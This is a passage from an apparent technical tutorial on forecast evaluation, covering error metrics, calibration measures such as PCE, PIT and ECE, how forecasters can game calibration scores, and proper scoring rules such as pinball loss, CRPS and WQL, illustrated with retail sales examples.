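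In one test on M5's retail data, rankings were more stable under sMAPE than under MASE. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, repeatedly split the series into random halves and ranked the top 50 entries on each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70 under MASE, 0.80 under sMAPE and 0.88 when they divided each series' total error by its total sales in the test period. They suspect that denominators based on history make rankings less stable, but say this may be particular to M5. These correlations come from scores that give equal weight to each of M5's twelve levels, from single products in single stores up to total sales. With a plain average over all the series, the correlation was 0.98 or 0.99 for every score.

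### How often the choice changes the ranking

On many data sets, the choice of score makes little difference. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found small differences in how methods rank on average, and these were smallest between measures in the same family (percentage, relative or scaled errors). Cerqueira et al. also say that most measures pick the same best model once the sample is large enough.

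Gilpin (2023), in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, provides similar evidence from physical systems. The study tested 24 methods on 135 simulated systems, such as the Lorenz equations, and computed 17 metrics. It reports the main results in sMAPE, partly because sMAPE correlates with the other metrics. However, almost any metric can detect differences as large as those between these methods. The best methods tracked a system for about 14 times as long as a small error typically takes to grow by a factor of 2.7, while others drifted away from it entirely. The simulated series are also smooth and lack the long runs of zeros found in shop data, so the result is weak evidence about retail forecasting.

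The rankings agree less on M5, where many products sell only occasionally. In their M5 study, Hewamalage and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between MASE and RMSSE, 0.89 between MASE and sMAPE, and 0.73 between MASE and the error divided by total sales in the test period. The correlation between sMAPE and absolute error weighted by price was 0.01. Most of M5's twelve levels are totals over many products, and these totals rarely contain zeros, so 0.94 probably overstates how well MASE and RMSSE agree on individual products.

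The same study also looked for the multiplier that would give each method's forecasts the best score. For individual products scored with sMAPE, that multiplier was zero for every method, so each would have scored better by forecasting no sales at all.

The scores can rank two forecasts differently even when the data contain few zeros. Davydenko and Fildes studied a European maker of household and personal care products whose staff had adjusted 4,779 statistical forecasts by hand. Only 4% of the months in the data had no sales. These are the scores before and after the adjustments.

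| Score | Statistical forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE, leaving out the most extreme 2% | 34.5% | 37.2% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Error divided by the product's average sales | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Geometric mean of error ratios | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Judging by two of the scores, the staff seemed to be making the forecasts worse, and a manager who relied on either might have told them to stop. Davydenko and Fildes trust the score in the last row, an average improvement of 10%, because a few products with low sales or short histories can distort the other averages.

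MASE favors forecasts of the median, and RMSSE favors forecasts of the mean. For a steady seller such as kettles, the median and mean are nearly the same, so a forecaster who is good at one is good at the other. For a product that sells one month in four, the median is zero but the mean is positive, so a forecast of zero wins under MASE and loses under RMSSE, even across a million such products. A shop that sells both kinds of product should report their scores separately, because the winner on a combined average can change with the mix of products.

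## Measure calibration

The shop's original kettle forecaster and the confident newcomer tie on every point score because they differ only in the spread they state, which is 50 kettles for the original and 10 for the newcomer. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to compare their stated probabilities with what happened, which mostly involves counting.

### Count the outcomes below each quantile

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall below a quantile or inside an interval. In a calibrated forecast, coverage matches the stated probability.

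| Week | 0.1 quantile | Median | 0.9 quantile | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 121 |
| 2 | 95 | 110 | 125 | 131 |
| 3 | 105 | 120 | 135 | 98 |
| 4 | 110 | 125 | 140 | 129 |
| 5 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 139 |
| 6 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 108 |
| 7 | 105 | 120 | 135 | 128 |
| 8 | 110 | 125 | 140 | 151 |
| 9 | 105 | 120 | 135 | 94 |
| 10 | 95 | 110 | 125 | 103 |

Sales fell below the 0.1 quantile in two weeks, below the median in four and below the 0.9 quantile in seven. The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) is the average gap between these shares and the stated levels. If $x_i^q$ is the forecast of the $q$-quantile for case $i$, and $Q$ is the set of levels, then

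$$\text{PCE} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left|\,q-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i\le x_i^q]\,\right|,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the outcome is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. The gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the PCE is 0.13. Adler and colleagues use nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. On that grid the PCE runs from 0 to 0.5, and a forecaster gets 0.5 when every outcome lies above all the quantiles, or below all of them.

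Some researchers square the gaps before averaging. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) gives a general formula that covers both the squared and unsquared versions. Squaring turns the kettle forecaster's 0.13 into 0.02, so a reader comparing two papers needs to know which version each used.

The PCE doesn't show whether the intervals are too narrow (overconfident) or too wide (underconfident). To measure this, Adler and colleagues subtract an interval's actual coverage from its stated coverage, so a positive difference means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. The 80% intervals above contained five outcomes out of ten, so the difference is +0.30. Adler and colleagues call the average difference over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals the centered calibration error. It can be zero even when the forecast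 is badly placed. If 2% of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile and 82% fall below the 0.9 quantile, the interval contains exactly 80% of outcomes, but both quantiles are too low. For this reason, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) list the coverage of each quantile beside that of each interval in *t0*, a report on a foundation model.

A PCE on the usual nine levels, 0.1 to 0.9, also can't detect miscalibration outside that range. The software released with Meyer and colleagues' first model returns the 0.1 quantile for any request below that level. When they requested the 0.01 quantile, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the returned value, compared with the 1% expected. The same fault at the top end would affect a shop that wants to run out of stock only one week in a hundred.

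### Where each outcome fell in its forecast

If the forecaster supplies a whole distribution, the evaluator can compute the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the distribution gave to values at or below the one that occurred. July's sales of 520 were 0.4 standard deviations above the original forecaster's centre of 500, which gives a PIT of 0.66. They were two standard deviations above the newcomer's centre, which gives a PIT of 0.98.

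| Month | Original forecaster's PIT | Newcomer's PIT |
|---|---|---|
| July | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| August | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| September | 0.73 | 0.999 |
| October | 0.34 | 0.02 |

A calibrated forecaster's PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of outcomes should land in each tenth of the distribution. The share of PITs at or below 0.9 is the coverage of the 0.9 quantile, so the PCE summarizes how uneven the PITs are. According to Bosse and colleagues, a U-shaped histogram of the PITs means the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a triangle usually means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low. The newcomer's four PITs already crowd towards the ends. If a forecast gives only nine quantiles instead of a full distribution, the evaluator can count the outcomes in each of the ten intervals between and beyond them. These histograms are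 noisy in small samples. With 64 outcomes and ten bars, a calibrated forecaster's bars should hold 6.4 outcomes on average, but bars of 4 and 9 are quite normal.

A PIT histogram doesn't show the order of the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster is slow to notice changes in demand, so the PITs are all high for six months and all low for the next six. The histogram could be flat, although anyone watching could have corrected the forecasts halfway through each run. One-step-ahead forecasts that use all the available information should produce PITs that are independent as well as evenly spread. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) tests for both, a combination that Mitchell and Wallis named complete calibration in 2011.

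### Expected calibration error is a different measure

Machine-learning papers often report an expected calibration error (ECE), which is a measure for yes/no events. The evaluator groups the cases by the probability the forecaster stated, compares that probability with how often the event happened, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{p}\frac{n_p}{n}\,\bigl|\,p-\bar{y}_p\,\bigr|.$$

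Here $n_p$ is the number of times the forecaster stated $p$, and $\bar{y}_p$ is the share of those cases in which the event occurred. Suppose the shop's forecaster gives a 10% chance of selling out on 80 days and a 30% chance on 20 days, and the shop sells out on 8 and 9 of those days, respectively. The 10% forecasts match the observed rate, but the shop sold out on 45% of the days given a 30% chance, a gap of 15 points. Those days are a fifth of the total, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. When the stated probabilities are all slightly different, evaluators group nearby ones into bins, and the ECE then depends on the choice of bins.

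The ECE puts each forecast in one group, determined by the probability the forecaster states, while the PCE counts every forecast at every level, and the evaluator fixes those levels in advance. An ECE of 0.05 and a PCE of 0.05 are therefore not the same amount of error. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) uses "Expected Calibration Error" for a different measure, the area between the density of the PITs and a flat line, which can be as large as 2.

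An evaluator can use the ECE on a sales forecast by choosing an event, such as sales above 550 kettles, and calculating the probability of that event from each month's forecast distribution. This makes sense if a decision depends on that threshold. The PCE suits a forecast that people will use in many ways.

### A calibrated forecast can be useless

Suppose the shop's fan sales are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 in each of the six cold months, and anywhere from 400 to 500 in each of the six warm months. One forecaster issues the long-run distribution every month, while another issues the distribution for the current season.

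| | Long-run forecaster | Seasonal forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 80% interval | 20 to 480 | 10 to 90, or 410 to 490 |
| Width | 460 | 80 |
| Long-run coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Long-run PCE | 0 | 0 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated over the year, but only the seasonal forecaster's predictions help the shop decide how many fans to order. The two differ in sharpness, the narrowness of their forecast distributions. Adler and colleagues measure sharpness by dividing the width of the forecast interval by the width of the same interval in the data as a whole, so the long-run forecaster scores 1 and the seasonal forecaster 0.17.

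Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it has no value by itself. The confident newcomer's kettle intervals are a fifth as wide as the original forecaster's, but they missed three out of four outcomes. Bosse and colleagues repeat the standard advice, from Gneiting and colleagues in 2007, that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. This works well as a goal, but it doesn't always rank forecasters. For example, it doesn't settle whether a forecaster with a PCE of 0.02 is better than one with a PCE of 0.04 and intervals half as wide.

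A forecaster can also improve average calibration without learning anything about the series. If only 70% of past outcomes fell below the 0.9 quantile, the forecaster can find the level whose quantile was above 90% of them and report that level's quantile as the 0.9 quantile in future forecasts. Dheur and Ben Taieb describe this procedure, quantile recalibration, which needs only a set of past PITs. It assumes that the future will resemble the past. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* fitted a correction of this kind on the earliest 20% of the forecast windows and tested it on the later ones. Calibration error fell for 62% of model-dataset pairs, and it fell most where it had been highest.

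### Calibrated on average, wrong in every season

The long-run fan forecaster has a PCE of zero over the whole year but 0.28 within each season, measured at nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. In the cold months, 20% of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile, 40% below the 0.2 quantile, and all of them below the median. In the warm months, no outcomes fall below the median. The errors in the two seasons have opposite signs, so they cancel over the year.

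Calibration errors can also cancel across horizons, if a model is too sure about the distant future and too cautious about tomorrow. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* compares several ways of aggregating the errors. Pooled PCE combines all horizons, while average PCE measures each horizon separately and takes the mean. Pooled PCE can never be larger, because errors in opposite directions at different horizons cancel. Some of the gap may be noise, since each horizon has fewer outcomes than the pool.

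The study also uses a stricter measure, which groups cases by the forecast value. In the months when a model's 0.9 quantile is near 500 kettles, for example, sales should fall below that value 90% of the time. This measure detects quantiles that are too low in busy months and too high in quiet ones. Every pair of model and dataset in the study had a larger error on it than on the pooled PCE. However, the long-run fan forecaster also passes this test, because its quantiles are the same every month and have the right coverage overall. Its miscalibration appears only when cases are grouped by something it doesn't use, such as the season.

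Measured calibration also depends on how the evaluator weights the groups. When Meyer and colleagues pooled all forecast steps on a large benchmark, outcomes fell below the median forecast 50.0% of the time. When they gave each dataset equal weight, the coverage of every quantile from 0.2 upwards was too low, by up to 2.5 percentage points, because the quantile forecasts for the small datasets were too low. A shop with a few big sellers and many slow ones can have the same problem, and should check calibration separately for each group.

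### The noise floor

Splitting the data has a cost. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a PCE above zero, because the share of outcomes below a quantile varies by chance, and the absolute value counts every deviation as an error. For $n$ independent outcomes, the expected gap at level $q$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,q(1-q)}{\pi n}}.$$

With $n = 64$, this is 0.030 at the 0.1 and 0.9 levels and 0.050 at the median. The average over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 is 0.042, and for general $n$ it is about $0.34/\sqrt{n}$.

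| Independent outcomes | Expected PCE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.084 |
| 64 | 0.042 |
| 256 | 0.021 |
| 1,024 | 0.011 |

Adler and colleagues suggest, as a loose guide, that a PCE below 0.05 is much better than one above 0.15. Their datasets each supply between 1,800 and 360,490 forecasts, although many of these overlap. With only 64 independent outcomes, a perfect forecaster would score above 0.05 roughly one time in four. With only ten weeks of kettle sales, a perfect forecaster would average 0.087 on those three quantiles, so the score of 0.13 is weak evidence of a fault. The interval coverage is somewhat better evidence, because a calibrated 80% interval would contain five or fewer of ten outcomes only about 3% of the time.

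Errors in a time series are rarely independent. If July's sales come in above the forecast, August's probably will too, so the two months provide less evidence than two independent outcomes would. If the errors follow a bell curve and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, the floor for 64 outcomes rises from 0.042 to about 0.06. With a correlation of 0.8, it rises to about 0.10. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) points out that when forecasts look $h$ steps ahead, PITs less than $h$ steps apart may depend on each other even if the forecasts are calibrated. For example, one event in the first week can cause all 64 daily forecasts from one origin to miss.

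Dheur and Ben Taieb show how to allow for the floor when the outcomes are independent. They measured the PCE of neural networks on 57 datasets (ordinary tables, not time series) and simulated the scores a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same number of cases. The networks' errors were generally high, but after a correction for running 57 tests, there was clear evidence of miscalibration on only 11 datasets. A test that assumes independence raises false alarms on dependent data. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018), a paper on weather forecasts, found that the classical test for a flat histogram rejected reliable forecasts too often, and corrected it for the correlations. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests in most applied work. If the forecaster can supply whole simulated futures, an evaluator can estimate the floor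 directly by treating many of them, one at a time, as the truth and scoring the forecaster's quantiles against each.

Estimated ECE also stays above zero even when a model is perfectly calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the estimate's bias grows as the true error shrinks. Comparisons between two well-calibrated models are therefore the least reliable, and leaderboards often depend on them.

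### How to get a good calibration error dishonestly

A forecaster who wants 80% coverage can issue an interval from zero to infinity in four weeks out of five and an empty interval in the fifth. The coverage is exactly 80%, but the intervals are useless to the shop. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) describe a trick of this kind in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) shows that the pinball loss exposes a similar trick, because it penalizes the useless intervals far more than intervals of a sensible constant width.

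A forecaster can also use subtler tricks to repair a poor calibration record. In the kettle table, three of the ten outcomes exceeded the 0.9 quantile. If the forecaster sets that quantile so high that no outcome exceeds it for the next 20 weeks, the record becomes three out of 30, which matches the expected 10%.

A forecaster can sometimes lower their expected calibration error (ECE) by misreporting probabilities, and *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this problem for yes/no events. Suppose a forecaster predicts each day whether a delivery will arrive before noon. The chance is 50% for the first 20 days, the depot is closed for the next 20, and the driver always comes early for the last 20. An honest forecaster says 50%, then 0%, then 100%. If 12 of the first 20 deliveries arrive before noon, the honest forecaster's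 ECE is 20/60 × 0.1, or 0.033. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on four of the days when the depot is closed, despite knowing that no delivery will come. The 50% group then has 12 arrivals in 24 days, so the ECE falls to zero.

A forecaster can also score better by being cautious than by being honest without any such planning. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) use an example in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster states a different probability every time, so each group contains a single case that either happened or didn't, and the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE close to zero. Binning reduces the honest forecaster's penalty, but Hartline and colleagues proved that under the ECE, its variants and the smoother measures they examined, replacing all of a forecaster's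 probabilities with their average never makes the score worse, whatever the outcomes.

### Replies from theory

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Hartline and colleagues constructed what they describe as the first perfectly truthful one, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It splits the cases at a boundary $b$, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two totals, and averages over all boundaries between 0 and 1:

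$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_{p_i<b}(p_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_{p_i\ge b}(p_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\right].$$

The expected square of a total is the square of its bias plus the variance of the outcomes. The forecaster's stated probabilities don't affect the variance, and stating the true probabilities makes the bias zero, so honest forecasts get the lowest expected score. But knowing the true probabilities barely improves the score. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the honest forecaster's expected ATB is $0.241/n$, and a forecaster who always says 50% has an expected ATB of $0.25/n$, only 4% worse.

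The proof assumes that the outcomes are independent and that the forecaster states every probability before seeing any of them. Time-series forecasters usually see earlier outcomes before making their next forecast. Gokul and colleagues proved that in this setting no measure that reliably separates calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones can be perfectly truthful, because after an unlucky run an honest forecaster can sometimes improve their measured calibration by lying. They also constructed measures under which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows, so this limitation may matter little in practice if those measures are used instead of the ECE.

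In *U-Calibration* (2023), Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues also objected that the ECE has no clear connection to how much a forecast helps the people who act on it. Their alternative, U-calibration, compares the forecaster with one who knows the event's overall frequency in advance and always states it. It measures the forecaster's largest shortfall under any bounded proper scoring rule. If the average shortfall per forecast vanishes as the record grows, anyone acting on the forecasts does about as well as by acting on the overall frequency, whatever their costs and profits. However, *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) showed that U-calibration can reward misreporting too. The benchmark is also low, because it is an uninformative forecaster who always states the same probability.

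Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, address that gap by splitting a score in two. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, equals a calibration part plus a refinement part. The refinement part is lower when the forecaster separates the cases better. Suppose the shop sells out every weekend and never on a weekday, and the test has as many weekend days as weekdays. A forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.25. One who says 100% at weekends and 0% otherwise has 0 for both. A forecaster calibeats another by achieving a Brier score no higher than the other's refinement part, which preserves the other's ability to separate the cases while removing the calibration error.

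Foster and Hart proved that if the calibration part of a forecaster's Brier score shrinks to zero, so does the calibration part of their score under every bounded proper scoring rule. Calibeating doesn't always carry over. Foster and Hart give an example where two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, and one calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under another proper rule. The choice among these rules therefore matters little for checking calibration, but it can change which of two calibrated forecasters appears to know more.

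## Score the whole distribution with a proper scoring rule

A forecaster can sometimes improve a calibration error by stating probabilities they don't believe. Proper scoring rules take away the reason to do so. A scoring rule gives a penalty $S(F, y)$ to the forecast distribution $F$ when the outcome is $y$. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution $G$ can't expect a lower penalty by reporting some other $F$:

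$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for all } F \text{ and } G.$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if any report other than the forecaster's true belief has a higher expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by being dishonest. John McCarthy stated the condition in its present form in 1956. Honesty gives the best score only on average, so a lucky guess can still beat an honest forecast in any one month.

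### The pinball loss for one quantile

The pinball loss scores a single quantile. For a forecast $x$ of the $q$-quantile, it is

$$L_q(x,y) = \begin{cases} q\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x,\\ (1-q)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y < x.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a forecast puts the 0.9 quantile of a shop's weekly kettle demand at 120. If demand is 100, the forecast is 20 too high and the pinball loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If demand is 150, the forecast is 30 too low and the pinball loss is 0.9 × 30 = 27. If the shop stocks 120 kettles and loses $1 on each leftover kettle and $9 on each missed sale, it loses $20 in the first case and $270 in the second, ten times the pinball loss in both.

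The proof of propriety takes a few lines. If the forecaster raises $x$ slightly, the loss grows at the rate $1-q$ when the outcome lies below $x$, and shrinks at the rate $q$ when it lies above. For a continuous distribution, the expected loss therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}\,L_q(x,Y) = (1-q)\,P(Y<x) - q\,P(Y>x) = P(Y<x) - q.$$

This is negative when $x$ is below the $q$-quantile and positive when $x$ is above it, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the $q$-quantile they believe is correct.

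Gneiting shows that the same construction works for any summary. Reading the summary off the forecast distribution and scoring it with a consistent scoring function gives a proper scoring rule. The rule usually isn't strictly proper, because it checks only that summary. For example, two forecasters with a 0.9 quantile of 120 get the same pinball loss for that quantile even if one of them thinks sales below 100 are impossible.

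### From a quantile to an interval

An interval score adds the width of a prediction interval to a penalty for any outcome outside it. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the formula is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}[y<l] + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}[y>u].$$

With an 80% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and each kettle by which sales fall outside the interval adds 10 to the score. If the interval is 80 to 120 and the shop sells 130, the score is 40 + 10 × 10 = 140. Sales of 100 or 81 would both score 40, because the score doesn't depend on where in the interval the outcome falls.

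The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval, multiplied by $2/\alpha$, so it is proper too. If sales are 130, the loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the 0.1 quantile of 80 and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the 0.9 quantile of 120. Here $2/\alpha$ is 10, so the interval score is 10 × (5 + 9) = 140.

### CRPS, the score for every threshold at once

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to the whole distribution. Write $F(z)$ for the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of $z$ or less. Then

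$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[y\le z]\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

At each threshold $z$, the forecast gives a probability that sales will be at most $z$. The squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if sales were at most $z$, 0 if not) is a Brier score, and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds.

For example, suppose the July fan forecast gives equal chances to sales of 200, 400, 500, 600 and 1,300, and the shop sells 500. For any number between 200 and 400, the forecast gave a 20% chance that sales would be no higher than that number. Sales were higher, so the right probability was 0%, and this stretch adds 0.2² × 200 = 8. Between 400 and 500 the forecast gave 40%, which adds 0.4² × 100 = 16. Above 500, the right probability was 100%. The forecast gave 60% up to 600 fans and 80% from there to 1,300, which adds 0.4² × 100 = 16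 and 0.2² × 700 = 28. The total is 68 fans.

CRPS is strictly proper because the Brier score is. If the forecaster's true probability for a threshold is $G(z)$, the expected Brier score for reporting $F(z)$ is $(F(z)-G(z))^2 + G(z)(1-G(z))$. Only the first term depends on $F(z)$, and it is zero only when $F(z)=G(z)$. This holds at every threshold, so reporting $G$ also uniquely minimizes the expected CRPS, which is the integral of these scores over all thresholds.

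An equivalent formula is easier to use with sample futures:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}\,|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. For the fans, a draw lies 260 from the outcome on average, and two draws lie 384 from each other, so the score is 260 − 192 = 68 again. The second term gives credit for spread. Without it, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median, whatever they believed.

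A point forecast $x$ is a distribution with no spread, so every draw equals $x$, the second term is zero, and the CRPS is the absolute error $|x-y|$. An evaluator can therefore compare point and probabilistic forecasts on the same scale, measured in fans. If the five outcomes really are equally likely, the full distribution has an expected CRPS of 192, whereas the point forecast of 500 has an expected CRPS of 260.

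Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) point out in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* that the formula would reduce to the squared error of the mean if it used squared distances instead of absolute ones. The rest of the distribution would then have no effect on the score.

### WQL, the usual approximation

CRPS is also twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels from 0 to 1. Many foundation models report only a few quantiles, so benchmarks average over those and divide by the total size of the outcomes. The result is the weighted quantile loss:

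$$\text{WQL} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{2\sum_i L_q(x_i^q,y_i)}{\sum_i |y_i|}.$$

For the ten weeks of kettle forecasts in the calibration section, the pinball losses add up to 35.7 at the 0.1 quantile, 75.5 at the median and 38.3 at the 0.9 quantile. Doubling the total and dividing by three, the number of quantiles, gives 99.7. The shop sold 1,202 kettles in those weeks, so the WQL is 99.7/1,202, or 8.3%. Scoring only the median would give 151/1,202, or 12.6%. This equals the pooled percentage error because twice the median's pinball loss is its absolute error.

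Those forecasts were overconfident. If the forecaster had set each 0.1 quantile 10 kettles lower and each 0.9 quantile 10 higher, one outcome in ten would have fallen below the 0.1 quantile and nine in ten below the 0.9 quantile, exactly matching the stated probabilities. The WQL would have fallen from 8.3% to 7.1%, even though the intervals would have been 20 kettles wider.

WQL approximates CRPS, and two WQL figures are comparable only if both use the same quantile levels and multiply the pinball loss by the same factor. For a perfect forecaster whose distribution is a bell curve, averaging the doubled loss over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a score about 9% higher than the true CRPS, because it leaves out the tails, where the loss is small. According to Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting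 Competition averaged the pinball losses without doubling them, so its scores are half as large.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hubs use the weighted interval score, which averages doubled pinball losses over 23 quantiles and doesn't divide by the outcomes. In a test by Bracher and colleagues, it differed visibly from CRPS only when the outcome was far out in the upper tail. The score splits into the average width of the intervals and the penalties for outcomes above and below them. Bracher and colleagues used this split to compare two models that forecast American flu levels a week ahead. The models scored 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points. Their intervals were about equally wide, and the difference in scores came from outcomes that the worse model's intervals missed.

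### Calibration inside the score

Other proper scores split in much the same way as the Brier score, so an evaluator can separate the calibration error from the rest of the average. The method needs two extra sets of forecasts. One replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that followed forecasts like it, which repairs the calibration. The other ignores the forecaster and issues the overall distribution of outcomes every time. Then

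$$\text{mean score} = \underbrace{(\text{score}-\text{repaired})}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(\text{constant}-\text{repaired})}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\text{constant}}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration is the part of the score that recalibrating the forecasts would remove. Discrimination is the improvement in score from telling busy months from quiet ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecaster.

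Three fan forecasters show how the parts trade off. The long-run and seasonal forecasters are both perfectly calibrated over the year. The third issues the seasonal distribution with every value set 20 fans too high. These are their expected scores.

| Forecaster | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | 108.3 | 0 | 0 | 108.3 | 0 |
| Seasonal | 16.7 | 0 | 91.7 | 108.3 | 0 |
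| Seasonal, 20 too high | 20.4 | 3.7 | 91.7 | 108.3 | 0.19 |

The third forecaster is the worst of the three by calibration error alone. But the bias adds less than 4 fans to the CRPS, while ignoring the season adds more than 90.

In real data, hardly any two forecast distributions are identical, so "forecasts like it" is hard to define. If the evaluator groups only identical forecasts, each group holds one case, the repaired forecast is the outcome itself, and the whole score counts as miscalibration. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the repair change the forecasts in any way that keeps their order, so that a forecast of more rain still means more rain. For one-day rain forecasts at Frankfurt Airport, the mean CRPS was 0.75 and the uncertainty 1.21. This method puts the miscalibration at 0.34 and the discrimination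 at 0.80, while three older methods put the miscalibration at 0.08, 0.16 and 0.18. The total is reliable, but the split depends on the method and is best treated as an estimate. The repaired forecasts also look better than they should, because the method fits them to the same outcomes it scores them on.

In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) use a plain regression for the repair, which is less flexible but less likely to fit noise. They also develop tests for the separate parts of the score and apply their method to daily forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on a US stock-index future from 2008 to the start of 2022. Banks use this quantile to judge how much they could lose on a bad day.

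| Forecasting method | Mean pinball loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using prices within each day | 4.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 | fails |
| Model using daily returns | 4.09 | 0.15 | 1.64 | fails |
| Quantile of the last 250 days | 5.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 | passes |

The method with the worst score is the only one that passes the calibration test. It reacts slowly when a crisis begins, and Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules which rely on such tests may lead banks to choose it. The top two scores do not differ by a statistically significant amount, but both are clearly better than the third.

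### Dividing by the outcome breaks the score

CRPS is in the units of the data, so a product that sells 1,000 a month usually counts for much more than one that sells 10. Dividing each month's CRPS by that month's sales to correct for this makes the score improper.

Gneiting's theorem on weighted scores shows that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by reporting a density proportional to $w(y)f(y)$ instead of the density $f(y)$ they believe in. Dividing CRPS by the outcome applies a weight of $1/y$, so the best report is the tilted distribution whose median minimizes expected MAPE. This raises the chance of selling 200 fans from 20% to 42%. After the division, the tilted forecast has an expected score of 0.311 and the honest one 0.387, where lower is better. On plain CRPS, the honest forecast scores 192 and the tilted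 one 223.

A similar problem arises when people judge forecasts only after dramatic events. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knew the true distribution for each case, another always gave the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" shifted the perfect forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome.

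| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | CRPS with weight on high thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Scoring forecasts only on the highest outcomes favors a forecaster who always predicts extremely high values, because those predictions look good whenever such a value occurs. Leaving out the other outcomes gives them a weight of zero, so this is another case of weighting by the outcome.

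The last column shows a proper alternative. The evaluator puts the weight inside the integral, on the threshold $z$ instead of the outcome:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[y\le z]\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

A shop worried about heatwaves could set $w(z)$ to 1 above 600 fans and 0 below. The score would still include every month, so it would penalise a forecaster who always predicts a heatwave for false alarms in cool months.

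### Dividing by a common total

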